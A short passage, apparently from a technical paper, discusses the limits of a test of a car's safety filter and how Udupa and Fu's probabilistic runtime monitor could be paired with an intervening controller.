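This test provides little evidence about whether the filter would make a detour to get a better reading. The goal lies away from the beacon, and the calculation covers only the next second, in which the car travels one meter. The filter also intervenes only near the edge of the unsafe set, so until the car gets there, its own controller determines what the car measures.

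Udupa and Fu's monitor can choose its readings directly at every step, but it can't act on its forecast. They suggest combining it with a controller that intervenes in time. The monitor would then need a new model, because its forecasts assume that the robot moves according to fixed probabilities, and braking after a warning would change those probabilities.
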